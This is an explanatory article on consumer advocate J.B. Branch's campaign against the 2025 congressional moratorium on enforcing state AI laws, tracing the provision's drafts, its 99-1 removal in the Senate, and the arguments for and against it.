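# J.B. Branch's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

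## The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, from May to July 2025

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to President Trump's budget bill to stop states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The clause became known as the AI moratorium. Senators rewrote it several times before the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. J.B. Branch, who led work on technology companies at the consumer group Public Citizen, campaigned against the moratorium throughout.

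Public Citizen is a nonprofit watchdog that presses Congress and federal agencies on behalf of consumers. In 2025 Branch was its "Big Tech accountability advocate", according to *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), the group's press release on one of the last drafts of the moratorium. He is now its Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He holds a law degree from Georgetown and a master's in public administration from the Harvard Kennedy School. Before joining Public Citizen, he helped build Louisiana's automated system for expungement, which takes certain criminal records out of public view and makes it easier for people to find a job or housing. In *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026), a Public Citizen interview, he described the project as evidence that technology can serve ordinary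 people as well as profit-driven platforms.

The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail where the two conflict. Hung (2026) points out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the moratorium would have blocked state AI laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule.

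The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget bill, which affected how its text changed in June. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits this procedure to provisions with a real budgetary effect. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that any senator may object to a provision under the rule, that the presiding officer then decides on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure, and that waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

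### What the House passed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its draft on May 11 and approved it two days later. The draft barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed the budget bill on May 22 with two changes to the clause, both recorded in Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker entry *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). The ban now covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws that carry a criminal penalty. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* quoted the committee's wording even after the House vote, and Hung's article still quotes it.

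The version that passed is Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI legislation. Under it, no state or political subdivision "may enforce, during the 10-year period beginning on the date of the enactment", any law or regulation of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The section barred only enforcement, so states could still have passed AI laws, as Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, though she thought they were unlikely to.

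The definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computation built on AI, machine learning, data analytics or just statistical modeling whose "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, was used to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

States could go on enforcing any provision to the extent that breaking it was a crime. They could also enforce a civil law that met three conditions, which the drafters joined with the word "and":

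- The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, to ease its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that people could adopt AI more easily.
- The law could place no substantive requirement on AI, whether on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax. There were two exceptions: requirements under federal law, and requirements under a generally applicable law (one that does not single out AI) that treated AI in the same manner as other systems with comparable functions.
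- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable and based on cost, and had to treat AI like comparable systems.

The rest of Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The ban would have applied to every state, whether or not it received any of that money.

### The Senate versions

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, took over the proposal. The House's blanket ban would probably have broken the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025). So the text that Cruz's committee released on June 5 dropped the ban and instead required states to pause AI regulation to receive federal funding, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

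The funding came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. The June 5 text added $500 million to the program and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. The full draft appears in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). The draft required states to certify that they were complying with the moratorium, barred the Commerce Department from committing BEAD funds to states that were not, and let the department "deobligate" (withdraw) grants it had already awarded to those states.

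The drafters kept the ten-year term and core prohibition from the House text almost word for word, but removed the exception for laws with criminal penalties. In the exception for generally applicable law, they cut the requirement of equal treatment with comparable systems and added the phrase "such as a body of common law", meaning law that judges have built up case by case, like the law of negligence.

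On Saturday, June 21, the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that the provision complied with the Byrd rule, so it needed only a simple majority, Marx (2025) reported in *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium*. In the text she cleared, the drafters had replaced "moratorium" with "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025), though the period was still ten years. Marx calculated that Republicans could lose only three of their own senators on the whole bill, and three of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, had already voiced concerns about the AI provision.

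Cruz released another revision on June 25. The committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, presented the pause as voluntary, binding only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million. Those states would have to suspend enforcement of their restrictions on AI for ten years. They would also have to buy their AI infrastructure through contracts negotiated by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, or find terms at least as cheap. The revision set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating those contracts.

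Cantwell replied the same day that the bill's wording still put the whole $42 billion at stake. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called the dispute a "$40 billion disagreement". The parliamentarian, who evidently saw a problem too, reopened her review, and on June 26 Cantwell told Axios that the drafters had to rewrite the provision (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). Hawley called the reopening "unusual but wonderful". On June 27 Senate Democrats announced that the provision could stay as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that an amendment to remove the provision would need four Republican votes if every Democrat backed it.

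Blackburn was the obvious candidate to be one of the four. She had argued that the Senate language would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, and her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers against imitation of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on new text that cut the pause from ten years to five and kept the link to the $500 million. It also exempted some kinds of state law. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* listed these as laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights (a person's control over the commercial use of their name, image or voice).

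The new text also put a condition on those exemptions. According to *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary that Arnold and Bullock (2025) posted that same Sunday night, the drafters had listed the protected categories as examples of generally applicable law. Earlier drafts had exempted generally applicable law regardless of how much it burdened AI. Under the new wording, such a law kept its exemption only if, in carrying out its broader purpose, it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Arnold and Bullock doubted that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would pass this test.

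### The collapse of the deal and the vote

The agreement lasted about a day. It quickly drew objections, especially to the burden test, and Blackburn's office confirmed to Axios (2025) that the deal was off. Pressure from the states had already lasted weeks. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states had opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling.

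On the night of Monday, June 30, Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision. Cantwell had introduced the same amendment that day with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, as she recounted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The operative text of Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment was "Strike section 40012." Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them in offering it. The Congressional Record also lists Democrats Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Andy Kim of New Jersey and Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as cosponsors.

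The Senate reached the amendment during a 27-hour "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators vote on one amendment to a budget bill after another. Cruz offered the compromise text on Blackburn's behalf and then withdrew it, according to the legislative database Bill Sponsor (2025). The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records that Cruz then spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m., voting on Blackburn's amendment was under way by 4:09, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against.

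Cruz, who had spent a month trying to pass the provision, was among the 99 senators who voted to strike it. He said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, an Associated Press report, also quoted Jim Steyer, who founded the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium. He too thought the result had been in doubt until the last hours.

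Blackburn told reporters that there were "problems with the language" of the compromise. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a statement from her office, she argued that Congress could not block the states from protecting people until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. Her objection left room for a later law that both created federal protections and preempted the states.

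Shortly after noon on July 1, the Senate passed the budget bill without the moratorium, 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House passed the Senate's version 218 to 214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee that had drafted the original clause, promised to keep working to preempt state AI laws.

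## Branch's case against the moratorium

Branch opposed the moratorium from the week the House committee took it up until the morning the Senate removed it. He issued press statements as the text changed, wrote two fact sheets for advocates, and submitted a seven-page statement to a House hearing. He also wrote an op-ed with his colleague Ilana Beller, who leads Public Citizen's work on AI bills in state legislatures. In most of these texts, he argued that states had protected people when Congress had not, and that the moratorium would take those protections away from consumers and give technology companies immunity.

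### The record of the states and of Congress

Branch and Beller (2025) reported in *Buried in Congress's Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight* that two-thirds of states had laws against pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images or video made with AI), half had laws against deceptive AI-generated election material, and 19 had laws on driverless vehicles. Many of the deepfake laws had passed unanimously. Several of their other examples came from Kentucky, Utah, Tennessee and North Dakota, which all had Republican legislatures, and this made it harder to dismiss state AI law as a Democratic project.

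Congress had accomplished less. The Senate had held a series of "AI Insight Forums" and the House had formed a bipartisan task force. The Kids Online Safety Act had passed the Senate by a wide margin but never received a vote in the House. Branch and Beller counted one recent exception, the Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

When the House committee debated the moratorium, its chair, Brett Guthrie, suggested that Congress would "get to" a national AI standard later. Branch replied, "There is no bill. There is no timeline. There is no plan." His reply appears in Public Citizen's *Statement for the Record* (2025), which he submitted on May 21 to a House subcommittee hearing on AI regulation.

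Branch objected that the moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them. Congress usually overrides state rules by putting a federal rule in their place, but the moratorium would have put no duties on AI companies. Branch and Beller called the result a "vacuum". The word fits AI-specific law, though general laws, such as those on fraud, would have remained.

Branch expected the regulatory vacuum to last because Congress had put off regulating social media. By the time states tried to regulate it, he and Beller argued, it was too late to prevent much of the disinformation, the loss of privacy and the harm to teenagers' mental health. The comparison is a good argument for regulating early but a weaker one for relying on the states, since Public Citizen conceded in its hearing statement that they too were "slow to respond" to social media. With AI, however, Branch could point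 to laws that states had already passed.

### The protections consumers would lose

The first fact sheet, Branch's *Stop AI Preemption*, addressed the House text after its drafters had exempted laws that carry a criminal penalty. Branch described the consequences by sector. If faulty software cut off someone's food or disability benefits, the state could not set up an appeal. Employers could use hiring software without the bias audits that some states require. He saw little value in the exemption because "civil law is the main way people hold companies accountable."

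In his hearing statement, Branch listed people whom AI had already hurt. A driverless car in San Francisco had dragged a pedestrian, children had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and police had arrested people because of mistaken facial recognition matches. These cases show that the dangers were real, but not that the state laws threatened by the moratorium would have prevented the harm, since states were free to legislate when it happened. Another of his examples, software that underestimated the danger from abusive husbands, came from Spain.

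The case for the laws themselves is easier to judge from two that Branch cited repeatedly.

Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Branch and Beller described North Dakota's law as a ban on insurers using AI for these decisions, with a licensed physician making any denial. The statute, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Prior Authorization for Health Insurance*, restricts only denials. It requires a licensed physician or pharmacist who has treated patients with the same condition to make each one. An insurer may still let software approve requests. The statute never mentions AI, and it bars denials by unqualified clerks as well as by computers.

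Branch feared that under the moratorium, North Dakota could no longer stop health insurers from letting software decide whether a patient's care is necessary. Under the state's rules, if a doctor in Fargo orders an MRI and the insurer's software rates it as unnecessary, that rating cannot serve as the denial. A qualified physician or pharmacist has to decide within seven days of receiving the necessary information, or within 72 hours in urgent cases. If the insurer misses the deadline, the scan counts as approved. The patient can also appeal to a physician who took no direct part in the first decision and whose pay does not depend on the number of denials.

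Branch read North Dakota's law as a limit on AI. Government Technology's *North Dakota Law Expected to Curb AI Influence in Health Care* described it the same way when the governor signed it in April 2025, and reported that it had passed one chamber unanimously and the other almost unanimously, despite insurers' warnings about cost. But Branch stretched the example. Right after citing North Dakota's law and a Kentucky law on state benefit systems, Branch warned that AI could deny Medicaid coverage without review. North Dakota's law excludes Medicaid. It protects people with private insurance, and its protections began only in January 2026.

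Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (the ELVIS Act) amended a 1984 law that already covered names, photographs and likenesses. The amendment gave every individual a property right in their voice and defined "voice" to include a simulation.

If someone clones a singer's voice, the act gives the singer three grounds on which to sue:

- A person used the voice to advertise or raise funds without consent.
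- A person made the voice available to the public, knowing that the singer had not authorized it.
- A person distributed software or another tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person had not authorized it.

A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the singer's behalf. The act exempts news, satire and some other uses that the First Amendment protects.

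This statute doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence" either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that the statute's ban on unauthorized use of a voice could apply with or without AI, while its software provision directly targets AI models and platforms that generate imitations.

Branch presented the act as a safeguard for artists, gig workers and "everyday users". Without it, he warned in the first fact sheet, people could be impersonated and have no way to remedy the harm. That overstated the effect of the House text, which let states keep enforcing criminal provisions. Violating the act is also a misdemeanor, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. But the singer could still have lost the ability to sue for damages and a court order to stop the use, a serious loss that supports Branch's point about civil law. His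 warning became more accurate in June, when Cruz's committee dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

Both laws appear in Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium*, the June announcement of a spreadsheet with around 200 entries. Public Citizen called the analysis preliminary and the list incomplete. In the announcement, it wrote that the moratorium "could" wipe out such laws, but then described individual laws as "voided" or "invalidated". The laws would have stayed on the books, but states could not have enforced them. The announcement also didn't explain why a law that never mentions AI would count as a regulation of AI. Whether the moratorium covered the North Dakota and Tennessee laws would have depended on how courts read the exception for generally applicable law.

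### Immunity for the industry

In his first statement, in Public Citizen's *GOP Plan to Prevent AI Regulation Is Unhinged, Dangerous*, Branch called the moratorium a "gift-wrapped favor to Big Tech". In later statements he called it a "hall pass", a "free pass" and an "immunity bill". He reasoned that companies answer for harm mainly because state attorneys general investigate them and injured people sue them. If the moratorium stopped both, a company could release a dangerous product and face no consequences for ten years.

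The moratorium exempted generally applicable law, so people could still have sued for negligence or discrimination, despite Branch's claim that there would be "no lawsuits". But in a letter organized in May by the advocacy group Demand Progress, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025, National Consumer Law Center copy), Public Citizen and the other signers argued that without AI-specific rules, regulators would often find it "virtually impossible" to learn enough about a system to enforce general laws against its maker. A rejected job applicant, for instance, might keep her right to sue for discrimination but never discover that software had screened her out. This argument is stronger than Branch's because it holds even if the exemption worked as its drafters intended.

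Branch also argued that the industry had lobbied for the moratorium. He said after the vote that the provision "had Big Tech's money and lobbyists all over it," but he offered no lobbying records in his statements, op-ed or fact sheets. According to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, large AI companies and their trade associations had asked for preemption in submissions to the White House's AI Action Plan, and then lobbied for the moratorium. The report added that some smaller companies had complained about the cost of complying with different state laws, and that their concerns "may not be baseless".

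Not everyone in the AI industry wanted the moratorium. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed. He warned that without a plan for a federal response, states would be unable to act and would have no national policy as a backstop. This is close to Branch's argument about the vacuum. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted Amodei and Public Citizen one after the other.

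### A federal floor

Branch did want federal AI law. In his first statement he asked for legislation that "builds on, not bulldozes" what states had done, and he repeated the request in later texts. He wanted a federal floor, a set of minimum national rules that states may exceed. In the hearing statement he proposed what the rules should cover:

- labels and watermarks on AI-generated content
- independent audits and disclosure of the sources of training data
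- protection against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing, employment and education
- a ban on advertising based on surveillance of users
- a right for workers to bargain collectively over automation
- safeguards for children and other vulnerable people against unsafe chatbots

The Center for American Progress, which also favors a floor, cited the Clean Air Act as a model. The act sets a federal baseline for pollution, and states keep the authority to adopt stronger protections. California used that authority to set stricter vehicle emissions rules, which more than a dozen other states adopted.

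A floor would not have given companies a single set of national rules, so it would not have satisfied the moratorium's supporters. It would also have required Congress to pass a law, and Branch predicted in Public Citizen's *Cruz AI Moratorium Is a Decade-Long Gift to Big Tech* that Congress would "likely continue not to regulate Big Tech". If he was right, state laws would remain the main protection for years, which is why removing the moratorium was his top priority.

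### How his objections changed with the text

In May, Branch mostly objected that the moratorium came with no federal replacement for state law. After the Senate draft of June 5 tied the moratorium to BEAD broadband money, he also objected to that condition. In Public Citizen's *Attempt to Tie Broadband Funding to AI Deregulation is Undemocratic and Cruel*, he accused Republicans of telling people that they could have broadband only if their state gave up the right to protect them from AI. When Cruz's side released clarifying text later that month, Branch said that Congress was "holding states hostage", and Public Citizen criticized the Commerce Department's proposed power to take back money that states already had.

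Branch's second fact sheet, *Stop AI Preemption Fact Sheet*, described the Senate text in two ways that don't quite agree. It first said the moratorium "would block all state and local governments" from enforcing AI laws, then said states could keep enforcing them if they gave up broadband money. The second description matches the choice the sponsors described. The Center for American Progress later defended something like the first, arguing that Cruz's early text would have bound states whether or not they accepted the new funds.

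The compromise between Cruz and Blackburn was harder to attack, since it was shorter and exempted several kinds of law on Branch's own list. On June 30 he called it "a clever Trojan horse". He objected to the condition that exempted laws place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A rule on how chatbots may talk to children burdens chatbots by design, so a company could always argue that the burden was disproportionate. On that reading, the exemptions would give the least protection to state laws written specifically for AI. The Consumer Federation of America objected to the same wording that day in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025). Branch went further and said that the condition undermined "every consumer protection law passed at the state level", according to Public Citizen. That is an overstatement, because an ordinary fraud law that treats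 AI companies like any other business would have had a good claim to its exemption.

### The 70 percent poll

As evidence of public support, Branch wrote in the second fact sheet that 70 percent of voters, and 68 percent of Republicans, felt that "states shouldn't be sidelined" from making and enforcing AI rules. Both numbers come from a poll of 1,022 voters that Echelon Insights conducted with Common Sense Media, an ally in the campaign.

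According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), the 70 percent agreed that Congress should not prohibit state regulation "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens" from online dangers. Including that reason in the statement probably raised the number, and Branch left it out. His word "sidelined" is closer to another statement in the poll, about not forcing states "to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", which 81 percent agreed with.

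When asked more directly about the provision, 59 percent of voters in the poll opposed it and 25 percent favored it, as Mahoning Matters reported, and Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31. A separate survey, the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), also found opposition across parties, ages and incomes.

TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), a poll the technology trade association commissioned from Morning Consult, reported that 76 percent of voters preferred a single national policy on AI development to separate state policies. Morning Consult asked this after telling respondents about AI development laws. The result doesn't contradict the other polls, because a voter can want a national policy and still oppose a moratorium that doesn't include one. In the Common Sense poll, 73 percent wanted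 both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Branch was right that most voters opposed the moratorium, but 59 percent is a fairer estimate of their share than 70 percent.

### The coalition

Public Citizen was one member of a large coalition, and other groups organized its main letters. Demand Progress organized a May 19 letter to House leaders and announced it in *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). More than 140 organizations signed, including the American Federation of Teachers, Mozilla and the Alphabet Workers Union. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), Demand Progress' June 25 letter to the Senate, called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail" and rejected any version of the moratorium.

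Between the two, on June 12, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led a letter from more than 50 groups, including the NAACP and Public Citizen, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*. *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* focused on civil rights, warning that states such as Colorado and Virginia might be unable to enforce accuracy standards for facial recognition and noting that six of the seven people such systems were known to have misidentified were Black. Public Citizen signed all three letters as an organization, and Branch's name is on none of them.

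Beller spoke for Public Citizen on the state side of the campaign. When 260 state lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats, wrote to Congress against the moratorium, she issued Public Citizen's response in *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others also helped coordinate an appeal to the Senate that more than 60,000 people had joined by mid-June, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025).

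### Readings of the 99–1 vote

Branch called the result "a major victory for the American people over the AI industry" in Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*. He urged senators to fight the rest of "this big ugly budget bill" and again asked Congress for a federal floor that would leave states "breathing room" to respond to new harms. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media read the vote similarly, saying in his *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) that senators had listened to a "rising and bipartisan chorus of opposition".

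The Center for American Progress was more cautious, arguing in November 2025 that the moratorium failed because its sponsors had contorted the text to fit budget reconciliation rules, and that the vote did not reveal near-unanimous opposition to preemption. It had no reason to play down the victory, since it also opposed the moratorium and its advocacy arm had signed the June 25 letter.

The size of the majority is weak evidence of senators' views on preemption. Cruz voted to strike his own provision and then promised to bring it back, and Blackburn opposed preemption only as long as Congress had not passed protections of its own. Drafting problems alone don't explain why the provision fell, because the parliamentarian had cleared a version of it and Cruz had a deal with Blackburn. Objections from inside and outside the Senate helped to break that deal, and Branch and his allies can fairly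 claim some credit. Once the deal was gone, senators had little reason to defend the provision, whatever they thought of preemption.

Some Democrats who opposed the moratorium were open to preemption on other terms. In June 2025, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and other House Democrats urged the Senate to strike the moratorium. A year later, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

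## The case for the moratorium and Branch's answers

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the center-right R Street Institute, proposed a pause on AI regulation in a 2024 paper for the institute, about a year before House Republicans put one in the budget bill. He counted more than 700 state and federal AI proposals and wanted Congress to hold back the burdensome ones during a "learning period", until policymakers knew which problems deserved regulation. The pause would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes, "open-ended algorithmic liability" and state rules that interfered with a national market. Thierer thought people would still be protected, because laws on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property already applied to AI.

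Thierer said in an interview that he had not written any of the bill's text, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, though he praised the bill as "an ambitious approach". Unlike the House text, his own proposal would have limited federal rules as well as state ones, and it would have made exceptions for areas of traditional state authority, including education, insurance and law enforcement. An exception for insurance might have saved the North Dakota law on health insurers that Branch often cited.

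### The 1998 precedent

Thierer's main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce". The ban was initially for three years, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), a list of questions and answers, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school and Thierer used the act to answer the charge that the moratorium would replace state law with nothing. Congress had not created a federal internet tax to replace the taxes it banned. It left the field mostly free and relied on existing law to deal with problems.

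In *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, O'Donoghue (2025) objected that the 1998 act dealt with a narrow question of taxation, while the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating an entire sector. She noted that even the tobacco industry accepted that it would need federal warning labels when it asked Congress to preempt state smoking rules in 1965. The bans also differ in their effects, since a tax ban reduces a state's revenue, while a ban on enforcing safety rules leaves residents exposed to the harms those rules were meant to prevent.

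The wider history also supports Branch's position. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) review how Congress handled earlier technologies and find that it does not typically override state law without a federal replacement. Frazier and Thierer also cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. But a federal agency had overseen aviation safety since 1958, and no equivalent agency oversaw AI.

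Frazier and Thierer also denied that the moratorium would create a vacuum, arguing that states could still protect people with laws that did not single out AI. They suggested that a state might prevent AI from discriminating against loan applicants by strengthening its anti-discrimination laws "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But such a law could still have fallen under the ban, because the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI. A rule for every lending decision, including those that people make unaided, would have been safer.

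Legislators were unsure which state laws the moratorium would block. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the moratorium would probably block the law's provisions on profiling consumers, although those provisions never mention AI. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, expected state privacy laws to survive.

### A thousand bills and the cost of compliance

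Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states, according to Frazier and Thierer. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". If New York and Illinois each passed a pending AI safety bill, he and Frazier wrote, a developer would have to meet two sets of reporting requirements and undergo regular outside audits. Google could afford to comply, but a start-up or a university laboratory might not be able to.

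Others in the industry shared the worry. After the Senate vote, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) that businesses "large and small" would struggle with a patchwork of state laws. He added that lobbyists find it easiest to win rules against their competitors while a technology is new and poorly understood. He thought developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would suffer most. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, did not endorse the moratorium in the remarks the IAPP reported. He said companies had found differing state privacy laws "manageable" because they shared concepts, but that a patchwork of rules for the most advanced AI models would be "really damaging".

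In his statement for the May 2025 House hearing, Branch did not dispute the number of bills. Opponents of the moratorium could fairly reply that most bills fail and many that pass place no requirements on companies. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 136 enacted by late November. Nearly half of the new laws dealt with deepfakes. Only 26 put requirements on private companies that build or use AI, and most of those were narrow, such as a California law requiring food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person.

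Other counts differ, partly because trackers define an AI bill differently, but they also show that the number of bills exaggerated the burden:

- Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, published by the Consumer Federation of America, found that 219 of 1,065 bills had become law. They also cited an IAPP list limited to bills that regulate private companies generally. It had 56 bills, of which six had passed.
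- Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report, found that about 30 percent of the 1,033 bills tracked by the National Conference of State Legislatures would have placed obligations on industry.

These numbers weaken the patchwork argument, but they also complicate Branch's argument that the moratorium would have freed the industry from accountability. If few state laws constrained AI companies, the moratorium would have lifted fewer constraints than he implied. He could still reply that a ban on deepfakes protects people without burdening developers, and that a ten-year moratorium would also have blocked future state laws.

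Branch answered the argument about cost most directly in an April 2026 op-ed, *AI needs rules -- and states cannot be forced to wait*. Branch wrote that companies build to the strictest major state's standard, often California's, and use it nationally rather than build 50 versions of a product. The op-ed's example was the California Consumer Privacy Act, whose standard many companies adopted nationally. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* likewise notes that the act influenced business practices across the country.

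This works when one state's rule is simply stricter than another's, but less well when states require different things. O'Donoghue pointed out that Colorado and Utah list different disclosure requirements, so a company needs a separate compliance process for each. She knew of no two state AI laws that a company could not obey at once. Differing laws therefore added costs, proportionally more for start-ups, but did not close off any market.

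### What record investment can show

Branch also answered the argument about cost by saying that the industry was flourishing. In his hearing statement, Public Citizen's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, he listed the valuations of leading AI companies, including OpenAI at $300 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Perplexity, a younger company, at $14 billion. He added that successful start-ups operated in California, New York and Colorado despite those states' comprehensive rules. The 2026 op-ed made the same argument, citing Nvidia's valuation of more than $4 trillion and a boom in data center construction.

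High valuations count against the claim that state law was crippling American AI, but they are weak evidence about start-ups, because a list of the most valuable companies leaves out any that failed or never opened. Colorado was also a poor example because its broad AI law had not taken effect when Branch submitted his statement, so companies could not yet have shown that they could thrive under it. The legislature later delayed the law until June 2026.

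Branch's testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in December 2025 undercut his argument that record valuations show regulation has done no damage. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) warned that AI might be an investment bubble and that valuations "dramatically exceed" what companies' revenue could justify. If investors were overpaying for AI companies, the valuations are poor evidence of what regulation costs. Branch made the same argument again four months later.

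The moratorium's supporters had no better evidence. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that compliance falls hardest on companies without a legal department. They cited a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell 12 percent, against less than 5 percent for large ones. The study suggests that demanding rules hurt small companies more, which would be just as true of a demanding federal law. But because the privacy law sets common rules for the whole European Union, the study does not measure the extra cost of complying with laws that differ from state to state. Nobody appears to have measured what differing state AI laws cost American companies.

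States can also exempt small companies from AI rules without help from Congress. O'Donoghue noted that New York had limited its proposal to the largest and most advanced models, known as frontier models. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they approach safety, according to MultiState. Pointing to such limits was a better answer on start-ups than Branch's remark that trillion-dollar companies are "not fragile startups".

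### One state's rules for the whole country

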